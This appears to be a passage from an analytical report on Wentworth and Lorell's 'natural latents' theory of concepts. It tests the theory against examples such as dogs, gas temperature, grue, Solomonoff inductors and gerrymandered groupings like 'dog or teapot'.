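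The two latents are not interchangeable. *Interoperable High Level Structures* proposes that nouns refer to latents shared across many objects, and that latents over the features of one object correspond better to adjectives. A car's colour is a latent of the second kind, since any small patch of the bodywork reveals it. On this proposal the parameter latent is closer to the meaning of the noun "dog", while membership is a property of one animal, as colour is a property of one car.

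### The charge of circularity

The two latents look circular. We need to know which animals are dogs to find the general properties of dogs, but we decide which animals are dogs by how well they match those properties.

Wentworth replies that a pair of definitions like this is empty only if one restates the other. The equations x = y + 1 and y = x − 1 are the same equation written in two ways, so infinitely many pairs of numbers satisfy them. The equations x = y + 1 and y = x/2 also define each quantity in terms of the other, but they have only one solution, x = 2 and y = 1.

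Clustering programs solve a pair of equations of this sort. One equation assigns each item to a cluster, given the properties of the clusters, and the other calculates those properties, given the assignments. The program starts from a guess and alternates between the two equations until the results stop changing.

Suppose a learner with no words for cats or dogs weighs three cats, at 3, 4 and 5 kg, and three dogs, at 21, 25 and 30 kg, and wants to sort them into two groups. The learner guesses that the groups' average weights are 3 and 4 kg, and puts each animal in the group with the nearer average. This leaves the lightest cat on its own and the other five animals together, so the averages become 3 and 17 kg. The two heavier cats now join the lightest one, the averages become 4 and about 25 kg, and after that no animal moves. Of the 31 ways to split six animals into two groups, only the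 split into cats and dogs satisfies both equations.

Wentworth and Lorell accept that larger problems can have several solutions, but they expect the solutions to be few and distinct, with most clusters the same from one run to the next.

A commenter on the post objected that clustering only moves the problem from the choice of objects to the choice of properties. A learner could compare animals on an almost unlimited number of properties, or axes, and people know to look at fur, barks and genomes because they already understand dogs. Wentworth agreed that the choice of axes is a separate problem, which the pair of equations doesn't solve, but answered that good clusters survive most choices of axes. A learner with only a set of scales would group a 3 kg chihuahua with the cats. If the learner also compared voices, teeth, paw prints and genomes, the chihuahua would match the dogs on nearly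 all of them, and leaving out any one axis wouldn't change the grouping.

This makes the clusters depend less on any single axis, but they are still robust only over some range of axes. Wentworth and Lorell recommend "a typical wide variety" but don't explain what makes a variety typical. In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, they say the choice of features for clustering is probably the biggest gap in their model.

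### Temperature in a gas

Physics has cleaner examples, because the parts can be regions of space or moments in time. Wentworth and Lorell begin with a gas in a sealed, insulated container. The parts are the exact positions and velocities of its molecules at two well-separated times, and the latent is the average energy of a molecule. Redundancy holds because energy is conserved, so an observer could calculate the average from the state at either time. Mediation holds approximately because collisions quickly scramble everything else about the earlier state, leaving only the average energy useful for predicting the later one.

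The same latent works over space. The parts are now regions of the gas at one moment, far enough apart that they don't directly affect each other. If the gas is close to equilibrium, its temperature, which is proportional to the average energy, is the same in every region.

A single molecule is as poor a choice of part as a single dog, because its energy typically differs from the average by about 80%. But a cubic millimetre of ordinary air contains about 2.5 × 10^16 molecules. The error in estimating temperature shrinks with the square root of their number, so their energies would determine it to about one part in 200 million. Any such region reveals the temperature, and someone who knows the temperature learns almost nothing about one region from the details of another.

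If the gas is in a piston, where it can expand, leak and exchange heat with its surroundings, temperature alone no longer mediates between regions, because the density of one region is evidence about the density of the others even when the temperature is known. The natural latent now has to determine temperature, pressure and density. Any two of these are enough, since the pressure of an ideal gas is proportional to its density times its temperature. If one observer tracks temperature and pressure and another tracks temperature and density, their latents are therefore equivalent.

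The natural latent also depends on which parts the observer compares. When two pistons containing different gases push against each other, their pressures become equal, but their temperatures and densities can still differ. Pressure alone is the natural latent between the pistons, while temperature and pressure together are the natural latent within each one. If the pistons exchange heat instead of pushing against each other, temperature is the natural latent between them.

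Conditions can change which variables are natural, as well as their values. In the Ising model, a simplified model of a magnet, tiny magnets on a grid tend to line up with their neighbours. When this tendency is weak, distant regions are independent, so the natural latent is a constant. When it is strong, most of the magnets point the same way, and this shared direction becomes the natural latent because any large enough region reveals it. Wentworth and Lorell think this kind of change in which variables are natural defines a phase change, such as a gas turning solid.

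A natural latent is therefore specific to particular parts in a particular environment. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* adds that aliens who landed on Earth might share none of our concepts until they had looked around.

### A chair as a rigid body

People see a wooden chair as one object, and Wentworth and Lorell explain this with two natural latents. One is the chair's position and orientation at a given moment, and the parts are the small pieces of wood. Anyone who knows the chair's shape can work out its position and orientation from any one piece, so redundancy holds. Mediation holds roughly because, once the position and orientation are known, only small vibrations of the pieces remain uncertain, and a simple model treats these as independent.

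The other latent is the chair's shape, and here the parts are the chair's states at well-separated times. The shape stays the same, so an observer can see it at any of these times. If people move the chair around enough, nothing about its state this morning except its shape will help predict its state next month.

The explanation fails to the extent that the chair isn't rigid. For example, you can't tell from the base of an office chair which way the seat faces. Even in a wooden chair, knocking one leg makes the others vibrate, so the movements of the pieces are not quite independent. Wentworth and Lorell suggest treating position and orientation as natural *given* the chair's acoustics and temperature.

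*Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* acknowledges a further problem in its discussion of a teacup, which arises when a room contains several objects. The variable that stays constant over time is then a summary of all the objects' shapes at once. The definition therefore needs an addition to separate the teacup from the saucer.

These latents also describe one chair, not the category *chair*. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* makes the same distinction between a particular ball and balls in general. People infer the particular ball from what they see and touch, and they also know that balls in general are roughly round and likely to bounce. To get from objects to categories, Wentworth and Lorell add a second stage that clusters the shapes and movements of many objects. They suggest that a noun such as "teacup" refers to a cluster of shapes, and a verb such as "free fall" to a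 cluster of movements.

Chairs may not form a good cluster of shapes. A commenter on *A Test Suite for Concepts* doubts that *chair* is a natural category, because rocking chairs, stools and aeroplane seats vary so much physically. Their common feature is that one person can sit on them, which is a different kind of unity from that of dogs or a gas.

### Laws, and the difference between changing the world and redescribing it

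Laws can be part of a natural latent even though people invent them and can change them. Wentworth and Lorell treat groups of people in a society, including its police and courts, as the parts, and the laws as the latent. If people mostly agree about what the laws are, and officials enforce them consistently, an observer could work out the laws from any of these groups, which makes the laws redundant. Since a natural latent determines every redundant variable, any natural latent over these groups must contain the laws. If such a latent exists, aliens who organised their knowledge around natural latents would have our laws somewhere in their model of us.

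Wentworth and Lorell deliberately set mediation aside here. They say that independence between parts at this level of abstraction usually requires conditioning on many lower-level facts. The laws alone don't mediate, because the groups also share a language, a currency and public holidays. Someone who knew only the laws could still learn which language one group speaks by listening to another. If there is a natural latent over these groups, it is closer to their whole common culture, of which the laws are one component. At best, the laws could be a natural latent conditional on the rest of that culture.

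A category can depend on human choices without being an arbitrary description. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with vehicles. Minivans and pickup trucks form two clusters, which would change if manufacturers built enough vehicles of new designs. Relabelling the existing vehicles would not change the clusters.

Laws work the same way. A legislature can change the law, but only because police officers, judges and citizens then behave differently. If one person privately decides that theft is legal, an observer will find the same laws as before. By contrast, anyone can create the grouping *dog or teapot* by stipulating it, without changing any dog or teapot.

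### Information that exists only in combinations

These examples work partly because the parts are large. A dog's face and a cubic millimetre of air each contain a vast number of atoms. If the parts were single atoms, the membership latent would fail the redundancy condition almost completely. As one commenter pointed out to Wentworth and Lorell, an atom in a given state could belong to a dog, a cat or an elephant.

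DNA is an exception, because a short stretch can identify the species, but many systems contain nothing like DNA. The commenter imagines a microscopic machine that can either extract resources or travel. The exact position of any one limb is compatible with both activities, so an observer has to look at several limbs together to tell what the machine is doing.

Information that is available only from a combination of parts is called *synergistic*. The simplest example is whether two fair coins match. As a latent over the two coins, this fails both conditions. The redundancy error is 1 bit because seeing only one coin leaves a full bit of uncertainty about whether they match, although seeing both leaves none. The mediation error is also 1 bit because the coins start out independent, but each can be worked out from the other once we know whether they match.

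Weak redundancy is too lenient to be a good replacement, because it admits latents that can be recovered only from nearly all the atoms, whereas people can recognise a dog from far fewer. Wentworth therefore suggested an intermediate condition, that an observer should be able to recover the latent from most random samples of, say, 2% of the atoms. He hoped to show that the probabilities of the atoms' states would then separate in some simple way given the latent, much as they do under mediation, with an error that shrinks as the percentage does.

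Wentworth himself noted that a construction using XOR disproves the simple version of this claim. The XOR of several bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise.

An example worked out for this report shows how the construction refutes the claim. A dealer wants to divide a secret bit among four people so that any two can recover it but nobody can recover it alone. For each of the six pairs, the dealer tosses a coin and tells one member the result. The dealer tells the other member the same result if the secret is 0 and the opposite result if it is 1. Each person ends up with three bits, one for each partner. Any two people can recover the secret by taking the XOR of the bits for their pair, but one person alone has only three random bits.

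Any half of the parts therefore reveals the secret. The secret is also the only information that every pair can recover, because no pair knows the result of the dealer's coin toss for the other two people. Yet the secret is a very poor mediator. Given the secret, one bit in each pair determines the other, so the mediation error is 6 bits for a latent that contains only 1 bit.

To extend this to larger groups, the dealer gives every possible group of the required size its own random bits, one for each member, whose XOR is the secret. Any group of that size then determines the secret, and any smaller group gives no information about it. But each part's storage grows enormously. With 1,000 parts and groups of 20 (2% of the parts), each part belongs to about 7 × 10^39 groups and needs a bit for each. Wentworth suggested that a reasonable limit on the size of the parts might make his claim true,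 but he didn't offer a proof.

The commenter instead proposed building up in levels, with molecules as latents over atoms and each higher level consisting of latents over the one below. He acknowledged that this doesn't quite work either.

### From natural latents to concepts

In *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell call natural latents "a foundational tool" from which they plan to build more expressive structures. They expect everyday concepts such as cars, trees, rolling and orange-ness to involve several latents that satisfy different conditions. For a simple clustering model, they were working on a structure with two sets of latents over different variables, each set natural conditional on the other. The membership and parameter latents of *dog* fit this pattern.

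Adjectives also need more than one latent. The redness of a car is a latent over patches of the car, and the redness of an apple is a latent over patches of the apple, but nothing in the definition makes these the same property. One solution in *Interoperable High Level Structures* is to imagine an object that is the car with some probability and otherwise the apple. If a latent over the object's patches stays natural as this probability changes, it is natural for both the car and the apple, so "red" can name the same value of that latent in each. This works only if the patches of different objects are already comparable. The post leaves open whether redness should be natural given that the object is an apple, or the category *apple* should be natural given properties such as redness.

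*A Test Suite for Concepts* criticises Wentworth and Lorell for relying on a few stock examples, such as gases, dogs, teacups and coins, for connecting them too loosely to the mathematics, and for very rarely discussing concepts such as friendship, loyalty or goodness. The post proposes a broader set of test cases, including oranges, a particular ball called Bluey, monogamy and consciousness. Oranges can be treated like dogs, with features of one orange or large sets of oranges as the parts, but it isn't clear what the parts would be for monogamy.

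## Gerrymandered groupings when the parts are fixed

Suppose a thing is equally likely to be a dog, a cat, a teapot or a spoon, and an observer can examine two parts, its shape and its material. Either part is enough to identify the kind, since dog tissue differs from cat tissue, the teapot is china and the spoon is steel. Each part also includes details that have no bearing on the other, such as which way the thing is facing or how pure the steel is.

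The kind, K, has an entropy of 2 bits. It is an exact natural latent because either part alone determines K, and the two parts are independent given K.

Any grouping L of the four kinds is a function of K, so an observer can determine it from either part, and its redundancy error is zero. Each part still reveals the exact kind, so the mediation error is the uncertainty about the kind that remains once L is known, H(K|L) = 2 − H(L). The figures below are derived from the definitions and given in bits.

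| Candidate latent | Entropy | Mediation error | Larger redundancy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The kind (four values) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog or teapot (yes or no) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Animal (yes or no) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog (yes or no) | 0.81 | 1.19 | 0 |
| A constant | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| The kind, plus whether the thing faces left or right | 3 | 0 | 1 |

*Dog or teapot* fails, as it should, but *animal* fails by exactly the same amount, and *dog or not* does worse than either. The last row fails in the opposite direction, because an object's material doesn't indicate which way it is facing.

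No condition that depends only on these probabilities can accept *animal* (*dog or cat*) and reject *dog or teapot*. Swapping the labels "cat" and "teapot" turns the first grouping into the second but leaves the probabilities the same.

Real dogs and cats resemble each other much more than dogs resemble teapots, but adding shared features such as fur and hearts to the example doesn't change the result as long as each part still reveals the exact kind. Someone who knows only that the thing is an animal is missing one bit, and both parts contain that bit. *Animal* would pass the test if the parts were too coarse to distinguish a dog from a cat, or if the method scored several latents together instead of one at a time.

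A natural latent is a whole sorting, and *dog* is easier to defend because it is one of the values of K, while *dog or teapot* and *animal* each merge two values. A test that accepts only words naming a value of K therefore accepts *dog* but rejects both *dog or teapot*, which is a bad grouping, and *animal*, which is a useful broad one.

### Odd vocabularies and rare exceptions

The test does not depend on vocabulary. Someone could replace the four ordinary words with two overlapping categories, *dog or teapot* and *dog or spoon*, as in the illustration of Quine's argument. Each category alone has a mediation error of 1 bit, but the pair is equivalent to K and so is an exact natural latent. The definition therefore determines what information two minds share, but not how either of them divides it into words.

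Allowing approximation also admits some strange groupings. Suppose that only one thing in a thousand is a teapot, and that dogs, cats and spoons are equally common. A latent that groups the teapots with the dogs, but keeps cats and spoons separate, has a mediation error of 0.01 bits, which is 0.6% of the 1.59 bits the parts share. The error depends on how common the odd member is, regardless of how odd it is. Real categories are never exact, and a tolerance loose enough to admit them will also admit "all dogs plus the Lone Ranger's horse", one of the meanings Xu and Tenenbaum's word learners have to discount.

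### A pattern copied between two pictures

Other arbitrary latents pass with no error. Wentworth and Lorell introduce natural latents with an art project in which Alice draws random purple and green lines on a sheet. She makes a copy, erases its purple lines and sends it to Bob, who adds random purple lines of his own. Both finished pictures contain all the green lines, and someone who knows the green lines learns nothing about Bob's picture by looking at Alice's. The green lines are therefore a natural latent over the two pictures, even though Alice could have drawn different ones.

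One commenter took this as evidence that natural latents fail to capture the intuitive idea of a natural abstraction, since "absolutely arbitrary things" can qualify. They also doubted that the general properties of a made-up category such as cakes have much in common with heat, which spreads according to universal physical laws.

Another reader replied that only the objects are arbitrary, not the latent. Two pictures unrelated to anything else are useless to reason about, so nobody needs a concept for what they share. But suppose many artists copy Alice's lines and found a movement, and rival movements form around patterns by Donald, Ethan and Frank. If business owners prefer Alice's pattern and programmers prefer Donald's, the lines on someone's wall become evidence about their work, so the patterns are worth remembering.

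The reply is right that the green lines are not an artefact of description. Someone who found both pictures in an attic would notice the match without having heard of the project. But the reply also concedes that the definition doesn't measure usefulness. The latent over the two original pictures, and its errors, are the same whether or not anyone founds a movement. The movements change how many other things the pattern predicts, but the conditions for two fixed parts don't count those things.

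A copying process can make even *dog or teapot* natural. Suppose a government taxes only dogs and teapots, and customs officers stamp each taxed item and put a tick beside it in a ledger. *Dog or teapot* is then an exact natural latent over the stamp and the tick, because each shows whether the item is taxable and nothing else connects them. The grouping began as a stipulation, but it now affects what people do and supports at least one new inference, that the owner has paid.

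According to a further comment on the art project, a viewer who wants to predict Bob's picture needs to know the rules as well as the green lines, for instance that neither artist will use a third colour. The green lines don't contain the rules, and a single picture doesn't reveal them. The rules are part of the probabilities, which the definition takes as given.

### Any population has general properties

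The parameter latent of a kind, which consists of its general properties, is even less selective because of a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti. Suppose an observer can draw items one after another without limit and considers every ordering of them equally probable. The theorem shows that the observer's probabilities are the same as if someone had first fixed the statistics of a population and then drawn each item from it independently. Whatever the population contains, its statistics therefore mediate between the draws, and a large sample reveals them, which gives redundancy.

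Suppose someone lists all the world's dogs along with an equal number of teapots, and two observers each draw 10,000 items at random. Each sample will contain about 5,000 dogs, give or take 50. Both observers will conclude that the items have about two legs on average, and that about half have spouts and half bark. They will agree about as closely as two observers who sampled only dogs. For someone who already knew these statistics, one sample would provide no information about the other. *Dogs and teapots* therefore has as good a parameter latent as *dogs*.

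A reader who noticed the connection with de Finetti asked for an interesting natural latent that was not of this kind, and was told that independence rules out little without redundancy. That is true in general, but with random draws from a population, a large enough sample is sufficient for redundancy, so the two conditions together exclude almost nothing.

The observers have to round the statistics of both populations, as they would a coin's bias. With 10,000 draws, the estimated share of dogs on the combined list is typically wrong by up to half a percentage point. If the observers start with no idea of the share and round their estimates to the nearest five points, their rounded estimates will differ about 9% of the time, when the true share is close to a boundary between two rounded values.

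### How the membership latent exposes a mixture

Large random samples don't reveal that the category is a mixture, because the ratio of dogs to teapots is nearly the same in every sample. One reply in a discussion of *Natural latents the math* mentions a stricter condition, which requires any single item to reveal the latent. The mixture fails this condition because a teapot provides no information about how many legs dogs have. However, *dog* fails it too, as the example of the three-legged dog showed.

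A better check is to look for a membership latent over the features of a single item. Every item in the combined list is a dog or a teapot, so that fact is constant and can't explain any dependence between the features. Yet the features are strongly dependent, since a spout predicts a lid and fur predicts a heart. If either of two features is enough to tell a dog from a teapot, the mediation error is 1 bit. The remaining dependence is much weaker for an item from a list of dogs alone.

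The mediation error for *dog* is not zero, however, because a dog with very short legs may well be a dachshund, which is evidence about the length of its back. *Dog* is itself a mixture of breeds, so it differs from *dogs and teapots* in how many bits it leaves unexplained. A list of dogs and cats in equal numbers also has a mediation error of 1 bit if either feature alone can tell them apart, so the check identifies *animal* as a mixture as well as *dog or teapot*.

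It works better against another objection, about groups that are too narrow. A commenter pointed out that any collection of dogs has a vast number of subsets, and that the dogs in each subset share everything dogs have in common plus whatever else they happen to share, such as three legs and grey fur. Thirty dogs form more than a billion subsets. No learner could store a latent for each, so the commenter asked for a principled way to predict which latents an AI system would learn.

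By de Finetti's argument, three-legged grey dogs have a parameter latent if there are enough of them to sample. But suppose that having three legs and being grey are unrelated to each other and to everything else about a dog. Someone who hears a dog's bark or examines its teeth then learns nothing about whether it belongs to the group. Membership is not redundant over the features, and it supports no inference beyond the two properties that define the group. By contrast, an observer could identify a dachshund from its legs, back, muzzle or genome alone, and then infer the others.

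Here too the error must be judged as a proportion of the entropy. Membership in the three-legged grey group is so rare that its entropy is just 0.011 bits, so the group would pass any test with a fixed tolerance of, say, 0.05 bits. It fails the proportional test because the bark leaves all 0.011 bits unresolved. The membership check answers only part of the commenter's question, because many narrow groups still pass it, including breeds, strains within breeds and families within strains.

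### Grue and the choice of probabilities

Goodman's word "grue" raises a problem that no check on membership can solve. In *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, Thorn and Schurz (2024) define an object as grue if it is green and examined before a time t, or blue and not examined before t. Every emerald examined before t is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but the second implies that any emeralds not examined before t are blue.

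*Green emeralds grue diamonds* points out that the two unrelated conditions in grue's definition are not enough reason to dismiss it. Goodman also defined "bleen", which swaps the two colours. For someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", it is "green" that needs the awkward definition, since a green thing is one that is grue and examined before t, or bleen and not examined before t.

*Green emeralds grue diamonds* uses a variant of grue in which an object's colour at each moment decides whether it is grue at that moment. This variant translates easily into natural latents. Suppose a stone is equally likely to start out green or blue, and the parts are its colour on the day before t and its colour on the day after. In a steady world, where stones keep their colours, colour is an exact natural latent of 1 bit. In a swapping world, where every green stone turns blue at t and every blue stone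 turns green, "grue or bleen" is an exact natural latent of 1 bit. The decoder for the first day maps green to grue, and the decoder for the second day maps blue to grue.

This is possible because Wentworth and Lorell require a decoder for each part but do not require the decoders to be alike. If the decoders had to be alike, *dog* would fail, because recognising a dog from its face is a different function from recognising it from its bark. We could require alike decoders only for parts that come in the same format, such as two photographs of one stone. But the format depends on the instrument. A camera that recorded "grue" and "bleen" directly would need one decoder in the swapping world and two in the steady one.

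Thorn and Schurz describe an observer, Tamara, whose sensor detects only whether things are grue, and who doesn't know the date. She examines some emeralds, finds that they are all grue, and then learns that t has only just arrived, so the emeralds must be green. Thorn and Schurz think she should expect other emeralds to be green as well, even though her sensor detected only that the ones she examined were grue.

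The latent in the swapping world is legitimate. If colours really did swap at t, grue would be the property that lasted, and a sensible observer would track it. But the two worlds look the same until t. The definition of a natural latent starts from the probabilities of all the parts, including those nobody has observed yet, so an observer must decide which world to expect before applying it.

Wentworth and Lorell's translatability theorem depends on the same decision, since it assumes that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the parts. If Alice expects a steady world and Bob a swapping one, each has a perfect natural latent, but the theorem doesn't apply to them. Wentworth has acknowledged in discussion that the theorem is not always robust even to small differences between the observers' probabilities. The natural latent conditions therefore select concepts for someone who already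 has predictions, and do not help solve the problem of induction.

Norton argues in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What Is New* that Goodman's riddle depends on a perfect symmetry between the two pairs of words, which holds only in contrived circumstances. A real stone's colour is connected to its chemistry and to the light it absorbs, and a swap at t would disturb those connections. But this asymmetry doesn't help the definition of a natural latent distinguish green from grue. If we add the stone's chemical composition as a third part, the asymmetry makes the decoders more complicated, but the swapping world still has an exact natural latent because the decoder for the second day can allow for the change.

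Thorn and Schurz describe ideal conditions for induction, in which sampling is random and the intrinsic properties of objects don't depend on which objects are in the sample. Under these conditions, a green emerald examined before t would still have been green if nobody had examined it, but it would not have been grue. Whether an object is grue depends on whether it is in the sample, so the sample is a poor guide to whether other objects are grue.

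This condition excludes grue but not *dog or teapot*. If half the items in a large random sample are dogs or teapots, then probably about half of the population are too. Thorn and Schurz accept such inferences even with "highly gerrymandered" properties, but add that natural properties are a more reliable basis for induction when the sample is small. Their view fits the result for parameter latents, where *dogs and teapots* passed because the samples were large. It also shows that the definition leaves out an assumption about the world, that objects are stable under sampling, which an observer has to add to the probabilities.

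### Requiring short decoders

If grue makes the decoders more complicated, an obvious remedy is to require simple ones. A more extreme case shows why some such limit is needed. Suppose one part contains a 20-bit pattern, and the other contains the same pattern in a code that randomly pairs each of the 2^20 possible patterns with another. If the code is fixed, the pattern is an exact natural latent. But decoding the second part requires a table of about 19.5 million bits, and two observers could hardly count on both having it.

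A limit on the length of definitions would also exclude a gerrymandered property that Thorn and Schurz construct without mentioning a date. An object has this property if it is blue or if it fits a complete description of some object in the sample. Every emerald in the sample therefore has the property, but since no two emeralds are exactly alike, an emerald outside the sample has it only if it is blue. The definition has to describe every sampled object, so it gets longer as the sample grows.

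However, a simple cap on length could exclude *dog*, because a program that recognises dogs in photographs is far longer than one that checks whether the top left corner is dark. The cap would also do little to exclude *dog or teapot*, whose decoder is only slightly longer than separate decoders for dogs and teapots.

*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* builds length into the definition in a subtler way. A Solomonoff inductor is an idealised reasoner that considers every program that could have produced its data and gives more weight to shorter ones. In the story, an inductor in a foreign bar points to an unfamiliar drink and asks for "one of those". The bartender is also an inductor, and after this single example brings a drink of the kind the customer expected.

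Each drink is now a long string of data, and the latent is a recipe. Given the recipe and a drink's private details, a computer can reproduce that drink. Mediation requires the recipe and all the private details to be close to the shortest possible description of the whole set of drinks. Redundancy requires the recipe and one drink's details to be close to the shortest possible description of that drink. The recipe therefore contains everything that any two drinks share and nothing that is missing from any of them. If two inductors find such recipes for the same strings, a short program can turn either recipe into the other.

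This version needs no probabilities, and *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* notes that its derivations also carry over to description lengths almost unchanged. Wentworth has offered the algorithmic version as a partial way around the requirement that observers agree on probabilities. A commenter objected that a similar requirement remains, since both inductors have to see the same strings. *Abstraction as a generalization of algorithmic markov*, a follow-up from December 2025, compares the observers' models instead, looking for the most compressed way to break down the computations of several models and treating any steps they have in common as shared abstractions.

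The algorithmic version excludes *dog or teapot* because a recipe for both would have to include instructions for making a teapot, which waste space when describing a single dog. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* adds a rule for sorting things into kinds, which requires each group to have its own recipe and different groups to share no information. In its example, eight drinks fall into groups of four, two and two. If such a sorting exists, it is unique, because two drinks must be in the same group exactly when they share information.

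But dogs and cats share a lot of anatomy and biochemistry, so the rule puts them in one group. That group has no recipe, since dogs share much with one another that they don't share with cats. The post's remedy is to let the inductors treat some knowledge as background. Given background knowledge of mammals, the remaining facts about dogs may be independent of the remaining facts about cats. The result then depends on the background, which here already includes the concept of a mammal.

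The green lines pass easily. A reviewer complained that *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* contains no rigorous example of an algorithmic natural latent, and Alice and Bob's project suggests one. Suppose every string begins with the same 1,000 random bits and continues with a million random bits of its own. No description of these strings can be much shorter than one copy of the shared opening plus every string's own bits, so the opening satisfies both conditions to within small corrections. The opening is as arbitrary as Alice's lines, and its decoder, "read the first 1,000 bits", could hardly be shorter. The general properties of *dogs and teapots* also have short decoders, since a short program can compute averages from a table of measurements.

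A short decoder may also be impossible to use. One of the proofs in the post recovers the shortest program for a string by running every program of the right length until the correct one finishes. This procedure has a short description but could take longer than the age of the universe. By the same standard, a long text and a version encrypted with a 128-bit key share nearly all their information, though nobody without the key could find it. The reviewer asked whether the results would still hold for complexity measures that a computer can calculate efficiently.

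### Short in which language?

Requiring decoders to be short helps somewhat against grue, but the result depends on the language. In an ordinary programming language, a single decoder that identifies grue things both before and after t has to contain the date. Picking out one day in a century takes about 15 bits, so an inductor that halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit would favour the steady world over the swapping one by about 33,000 to 1. In a language whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen", the decoder for green has to contain the date, and the odds are reversed. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* describes it as confusing that a formal version of Occam's razor has a free parameter of this kind, the choice of the machine that runs the programs.

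The standard defence is that the choice of language makes only a limited difference, because the lengths of the shortest descriptions of anything in two general-purpose languages differ by at most the length of a program that translates between the languages. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* suggests in a footnote that inductors with different machines could add this length to their error tolerance.

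This works for the scrambled pattern, because a language in which its decoder was short would have to include the table of 19.5 million bits, and a translator from that language into an ordinary one would be about as long as the table. It doesn't work for grue, because a translator between the language of green and the language of grue needs little more than the date, so it is about as many bits long as the advantage in dispute. The short-decoder condition can therefore exclude groupings that are hugely complicated in every reasonable language, but it can't exclude grue.

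Evidence would eventually correct someone who started with the wrong language. An inductor that began with 33,000 to 1 odds in favour of the swapping world would be very surprised to see a green stone stay green after t, but would then make the same predictions as everyone else. Before t, however, neither the evidence nor the definition of a natural latent gives the inductor any reason to change.

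Simplicity can also be defined geometrically, but this runs into the same difficulty. *Conceptual spaces* (Scholz and Vosgerau, 2025) discusses a proposal by the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors, who represents things as points in a space where similar things are close together. He requires a natural property to occupy a convex region, so that anything between two members is also a member. *Green* meets this requirement, but *grue* doesn't, because its region splits in two at t. *Dog or teapot* should fail for the same reason, while *animal* could pass if everything between a dog and a cat is an animal. This would separate the two groupings that tied in the four-kind example. But the result depends on which dimensions the space has, and Scholz and Vosgerau warn that someone free to choose the space might make even "cat-or-electron" natural.

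## Who chooses the parts

In every example so far, somebody chose the parts before looking for a latent. The translatability theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob agree on the parts. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture parts that are separate in space or time, but their mathematics works for any two variables, including two that no sensible observer would choose.

A natural latent contains everything that X1 and X2 share, and what they share depends partly on how someone divided the world into X1 and X2. A bad division can therefore produce an artefact whose errors are exactly zero. This can happen in at least two ways, by combining unrelated things or by counting one thing twice. This report derives the figures for both from the definitions.

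### Gluing a dog to a teapot

Suppose a room contains a dog and a teapot. The dog belongs to one of eight equally common breeds, and the teapot has one of four equally common glazes, independent of the dog's breed. An observer collects a hair from the dog's muzzle, a hair from its tail, a chip from the teapot's spout and a chip from its lid. Either hair is enough to identify the breed, and either chip is enough to identify the glaze. The samples have nothing else in common.

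If the two hairs are the parts, the breed is an exact natural latent of 3 bits. If the two chips are the parts, the glaze is an exact natural latent of 2 bits. But suppose the observer puts the muzzle hair and the spout chip in one bag and the tail hair and the lid chip in another, and treats each bag as a part. Either bag reveals both the breed and the glaze, and someone who knows both learns nothing more about one bag from the other. The pair (breed, glaze) is therefore an exact natural latent of 5 bits. Neither variable is a natural latent of the bags on its own, because the breed leaves 2 bits of what the bags share unexplained and the glaze leaves 3.

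The information in the pair is real, and anyone who can explain the dependence between the bags must have it. The artefact is the combination of two unrelated facts into one latent. The same thing happened in the teacup and saucer example, where the variable that stayed constant over time summarised every object in the room.

Treating the four samples as separate parts excludes the pair of breed and glaze only under strong redundancy, which requires each sample alone to reveal the latent variable. The pair fails because a hair reveals nothing about the glaze, but the breed also fails because a chip reveals nothing about the dog. Weak redundancy requires only that any three samples together reveal the variable, so the pair passes, since any three include at least one hair and one chip.

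A latent that ought to stay whole can also split into independent pieces, so the fact that this one does is not enough to show that it is glued. For example, when a thing is equally likely to be a dog, a cat, a teapot or a spoon, its kind splits into two independent yes-or-no answers, to "is it an animal?" and "is it a dog or a teapot?" A better reason for separating the breed from the glaze is that some samples reveal one and not the other. Bagging the samples hides this. Condensation, a theory that scores a whole set of latents at once, uses this kind of evidence to split a glued latent.

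Gluing interferes less with translation. Suppose Alice's parts are the two hairs and Bob's are the two bags. Bob's latent makes the bags independent, so it also makes anything in one bag independent of anything in the other, including the hairs. It therefore mediates between Alice's parts and determines the breed. Alice's latent need not determine Bob's, because it may contain nothing about the glaze.

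More generally, if each of Alice's parts can be computed from the matching part of Bob's, her natural latents are functions of any latent that explains his parts. So Alice can count on more observers sharing her latents if she finds them in small parts. But the parts can't be too small, because she can learn almost nothing about the temperature of a gas from a single molecule.

### Counting one thing twice

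A and B are independent coin tosses. If X1 is A and X2 is the pair (A, B), then A is an exact natural latent of 1 bit, because either part is enough to determine A, and A fully determines X1. Two regions of a gas share a latent because they have the same temperature, but X1 and X2 share one only because the same toss is included in both.

If each pixel of television static is independently black or white at random, separate regions of the screen share no information. But if two crops overlap by ten pixels, the colours of those ten pixels are an exact natural latent of 10 bits. If somebody moves the crops, the latent becomes the colours of a different ten. An observer can turn any variable, even *dog or teapot*, into a natural latent by including it in both parts.

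Each picture in Alice and Bob's art project had its own copy of the green lines, so someone could paint over the lines in one picture without changing the other. But a pixel in both crops is a single pixel, so changing it changes both crops.

Overlap is harder to notice in data that people have already processed. Suppose a vet weighs a dog once, writes the weight on a chart, and uses it to calculate the dose on a prescription. If the scales read 2 kg too high, the chart and the prescription both reflect the error, so their shared latent is the reading on the scales, including the error. Two weighings on different scales would share the dog's weight but not the error.

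### Keeping the parts apart

Requiring parts to occupy different places excludes the overlapping crops but not the bags, because a part can still consist of scattered pieces. Even if each part must also be a single connected region, a line down the middle of the room may still put half of the dog and half of the teapot on each side if the dog is asleep against the table.

A strict rule that parts must occupy separate regions of space would also exclude good examples. Wentworth and Lorell's features of a dog include its face and its genome, and nearly every cell of the face contains a copy of the genome. An investigator can photograph the face and take the genome from a blood sample, but this separates only the measurements.

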